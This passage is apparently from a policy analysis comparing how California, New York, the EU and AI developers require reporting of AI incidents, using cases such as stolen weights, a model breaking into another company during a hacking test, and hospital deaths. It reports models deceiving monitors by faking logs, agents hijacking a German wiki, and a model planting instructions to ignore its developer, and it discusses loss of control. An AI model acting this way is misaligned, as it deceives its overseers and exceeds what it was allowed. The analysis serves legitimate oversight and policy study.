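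| Thieves copy a model's weights | No | No firm promise | No | No | No | Yes for signatories, 5 days; uncertain for others |
| Model deceives a monitor in internal use | Yes, if it is scheming; no fixed limit | OpenAI: publication, usually in 6 or 12 business days | No | Uncertain | Uncertain | Probably not; perhaps an updated model report |
| Model on sale contributes to four deaths | No item for incidents | No firm promise | No | Uncertain; yes if the developer lost control of the model | Uncertain; yes if the developer lost control of the model | Yes; 10 days |

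The companies' promises on capability thresholds are uncertain because each has a condition. Google's, for example, applies only if the risk is unmitigated. Anthropic's June promise to give government partners early access should cover a model that can break into well-defended networks, but "early" could mean the week before release.

### "Evaluation" and "increased risk"

If the model in the hacking test broke into the other company without deceiving its developer, the state laws clearly require no report, because nobody was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. If it also faked its logs, the duty to report depends, as it did for Hugging Face, on whether a hacking test falls under the exception for evaluations. California's officials have not published an interpretation of that exception, and New York's office could interpret the same words differently.

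The exception for evaluations does not apply to the model that faked a log, because it did so during routine coding. The developer makes the initial judgment of whether the deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", and must report it if it does.

Real cases published by OpenAI show how hard this decision could be. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes an unreleased model in the Astra family that added instructions to its summaries of its own earlier work, including directions to ignore messages from its developer. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. In another case, models in training tried to conceal their mistakes and invented missing historical data.

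A developer that caught its model deceiving it could argue that its monitoring works and the risk is no higher than before, although one catch does not show how many deceptions the monitor missed. The developer could also judge the risk by its own scale. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, puts a model in the second of three tiers for loss of control if it can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods. If a case of deception moved a model up a tier, the company could hardly deny that the risk had increased. But a few clumsy attempts would not move a model up, and OpenAI describes most of these tiers as exploratory. A developer using such a scale would probably decide that most cases of deception were not reportable.

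### "Discovery"

Suppose the faked log does meet the condition about risk. An automated monitor flags the log on 2 November, an engineer reads it and suspects deception on 9 November, and the safety team confirms this on 23 November. California's report is due on 24 November if the engineer's suspicion counts as discovery, or on 8 December if only the confirmation does. New York's is due on 12 November if the engineer had enough facts for a reasonable belief, and otherwise on 26 November.

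A reporting deadline that runs from discovery also sets no limit on how long an incident can go unnoticed. Fried and Sabin date the earliest of OpenAI's six cases to October 2025. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September 2026, describes all six as behaviour the company had observed in the previous six months. If both are right, OpenAI took more than four months to notice the earliest case, and no reporting deadline would have been running during that time.

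### "Loss of control"

The state laws may not require a report on the four hospital deaths. The model did what the staff asked and made a mistake, which is hard to describe as a loss of control. The deaths don't fit the catastrophic-risk category either, because four is far below the threshold of 50 and a wrong dose does not involve a weapon, a crime or a model evading control.

If the model were instead an agent that altered the doses after staff had told it not to, the incident would look much more like a loss of control, and the company would probably have to report it. If the same agent were still running in other hospitals, the company would also have to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Many harder cases fall between these two, such as an agent that misunderstands an instruction and then acts on its own for an hour.

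The state laws also require that the loss of control was "causing" death or injury. A developer could argue that the nurse who gave the drug without checking the dose caused the deaths, and that the model only contributed. The EU definition rules out this defence because it covers indirect causes. A signatory of the Code would have ten days to report after becoming aware of its model's involvement. Becoming aware could take weeks, because the hospital would learn of the deaths first and might not suspect the software.

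### "Placed on the market"

For events involving unreleased models, the result under EU rules depends on whether the duty to report incidents applies before a developer places a model on the market. If it does, the break-in during the hacking test is probably reportable within five days, because the Code lists cyberattacks. But the Act does not list them, so the company could still argue that the copied code was not serious harm to property. The question of whether the duty applies before release does not arise for the stolen weights, because that model is already on sale, but a developer that had not signed the Code could still dispute that a theft alone is reportable.

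The model that faked a log caused none of the harms in the EU definition, so the company probably does not have to file an incident report, even if the Act covers unreleased models. The company may still have to tell the AI Office about the deception by updating a model report. The Code, as reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists a near miss involving "the model or a similar model" as one reason for an update. If the unreleased model closely resembles one on sale, the company could therefore have to update the report on the model on sale.

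This would be a slow way to notify the AI Office. The company may take a "reasonable amount of time" to complete the update and has five business days after approving it to send it. The company would also have to accept that the two models are similar and that the deception weakens its case. It would find the second point hard to deny if its original report had relied on monitoring to keep the model safe, because signatories must state in advance what would invalidate their case.

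### Detection, secrecy and harm

Under every set of rules in the table, the developer has to notice the event and then classify it. The German wiki that OpenAI's agents took over in the spring shows that both steps can go wrong. According to Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website*, two outside researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, found the activity in late August while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised behaviour by AI agents. They counted more than 15,000 edits.

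OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the wiki for weeks before the company said anything. In The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, OpenAI said it had handled the Hugging Face break-in as a security incident but had seen the wiki as more like a research finding. The two events do differ, since only the break-in affected another company's security. But OpenAI's framework has its response team analyse safety incidents to determine whether the law requires a report, and an event that staff regard as a research finding may never reach that team.

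OpenAI's new process partly addresses this. Any employee can flag suspected misalignment for the safety and alignment teams to review, and staff who think the company should disclose a case can appeal to senior leaders if colleagues overrule them. OpenAI discloses cases within six business days if they need no further investigation and within twelve if they need a minor one. Complex cases, usually those that involve other companies, take longer. However, the company makes every decision itself, and it promises to inform the public but doesn't commit to notifying any agency.

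Reports that reach a government are mostly confidential. KQED contrasts this with California's rule for ordinary hacking, which requires companies to disclose data breaches. The Commission did not even disclose when it received OpenAI's report on the wiki, according to Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*.

Most triggers also require harm. The Next Web points out that a model's unintended behavior has no obvious reporting deadline if it has no concrete consequences. OpenAI said something similar when it explained why it needed its own framework, and it is largely right about deception that harms nobody. The outlet had earlier objected that OpenAI has signed the EU's Code, which does set deadlines, but those are for breaches, deaths and other serious harm.

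### Speed, stolen weights and internal use

New York has the shortest usual deadline. If a model escaped its developer's control and killed someone, New York would receive a report within three days, the EU within ten and California within fifteen. For a break-in during a test, the EU's deadline is five days, but New York may not require a report at all.

Companies have sometimes reported incidents faster than any of these rules require. Foo reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told the Commission about their models' hacking incidents before the incidents became public. Anthropic's models had got into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. Both developers informed the Commission promptly, even though it could not fine developers of general-purpose models until 2 August. They may have wanted a good relationship with the office that would soon enforce the rules. If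 so, a regulator with strong powers may learn more than its rules require companies to report.

The rules differ most clearly on stolen model weights, since only the EU's Code sets a deadline for reporting a theft that has hurt nobody. The US federal government would probably be best able to find foreign thieves, but its own AI scheme gives it no right to a report. The developer might call the FBI anyway to protect its property.

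The state laws cover internal use better, because their definitions of an incident do not depend on release and large developers must send regular summaries of the risk from such use. The EU receives much fuller information about each new model, but usually not until release. A European official might therefore know far more than a Californian one about released models, but less about a model that a company has used internally for six months.

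### Distance from the checklists

The checklists mainly cover models that cross a capability threshold or deceive their developer. No law in the table requires a company to promptly notify any government that a model has crossed a threshold. Two states might require prompt notice of deception, if the developer agrees that the risk has increased. A company clearly has to notify a government within days in only two cases, both in the EU and neither covered by the checklists: the theft of weights, if the company has signed the Code, and the four deaths.

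An earlier draft of California's SB 53 came somewhat closer to the checklists. Committee amendments in July 2025 would have required developers to disclose when their models exceeded capability thresholds and to document how they responded, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. This information would have appeared in safety protocols and transparency reports, so even that draft might not have produced a warning before release.

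### A fault or a first step

People who see the gap as a fault can argue that the laws mostly make companies report what governments would hear about anyway. Four deaths in a hospital would normally lead to an inquiry, and a company has good reason to complain if a model breaks into its computers. But nobody outside the developer can see a test result or a faked log. Officials also have the most time to prevent harm in those two cases, so a reporting law is most useful for the events that existing laws cover least well.

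The lawmakers' stated aims support this criticism. California's law and the New York State Senate text both justify timely reports partly because dangerous capabilities may emerge, yet a company that finds one in testing has no duty to report it promptly. Reporting it would take little extra work, because both states already require large developers to define thresholds and assess their models against them. OpenAI's promise to publish simple cases of misalignment within six business days suggests that companies could also report deception quickly.

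Alex Bores, the assemblyman who wrote New York's original bill, criticised Newsom's veto of SB 1047, telling Mission Local that in national security "you don't wait for an attack and then decide what to ...".

One argument for regarding the laws as a first step is that a narrow duty was better than none, if the realistic alternative in 2025 was another veto. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, after eight members of Congress from California told him that the concerns behind it were "hypothetical". Scott Wiener told KQED that he had worked with the governor on a successor, SB 53, that was "meaningful and impactful, and that he would sign". Wiener still considers SB 53 a strong law but does not think the work is finished.

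Starting with harm also makes sense because a court can establish that a death or injury occurred, which matters when a company faces a penalty for failing to report. Each company writes its own capability thresholds. If crossing one triggered a legal duty, a cautious company with low thresholds would report often, while a careless one could avoid reporting by setting its thresholds high or wording them vaguely. ARI's blueprint would have a regulator check the triggers, but no American regulator currently has that job.

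Officials also need enough expertise to use the reports they receive. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter wrote that the AI Office's safety unit should grow to 100 staff, even though that office specialises in AI. A state emergency agency or financial regulator would find it harder to judge what a new hacking result meant. If these offices first received a few reports of serious incidents, they could build up their staff before having to deal with thousands of ambiguous ones.

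This defence is more convincing if the laws have a way to improve. From 2028, New York's office must use its annual report to list any updates to the act that it recommends, and it can make some rules itself. California's Department of Technology will review the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers the law covers but, according to AGORA's copy of the law, not the definition of a critical safety incident. ARI criticised SB 53 as a model for federal law partly because it was hard to update, and wanted agencies to be able to start setting formal standards themselves. California's November recommendation to expand incident reporting partly answers this criticism, although the legislature still has to act on it.

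The first-step argument is strongest for capability thresholds, where it is hard to write a fair trigger for reporting, and much weaker for stolen weights. A company can recognise a confirmed theft without difficult judgments about risk, such thefts are unlikely to overwhelm an office with reports, and the EU's Code already sets a deadline for reporting them. SB 1047 and the first version of New York's act both covered some thefts that had hurt nobody, so lawmakers chose a narrower duty even though they knew how to write a broader one.

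Deception is a different case, because both states already accept that officials should sometimes hear about a model before it hurts anyone. The remaining question is how to word one condition, that the risk has materially increased. If the laws instead required a report whenever a model deceived its developer to evade monitoring in ordinary use, the developer would no longer have to make that judgment. Officials would receive more trivial reports, but they could judge the risk themselves.
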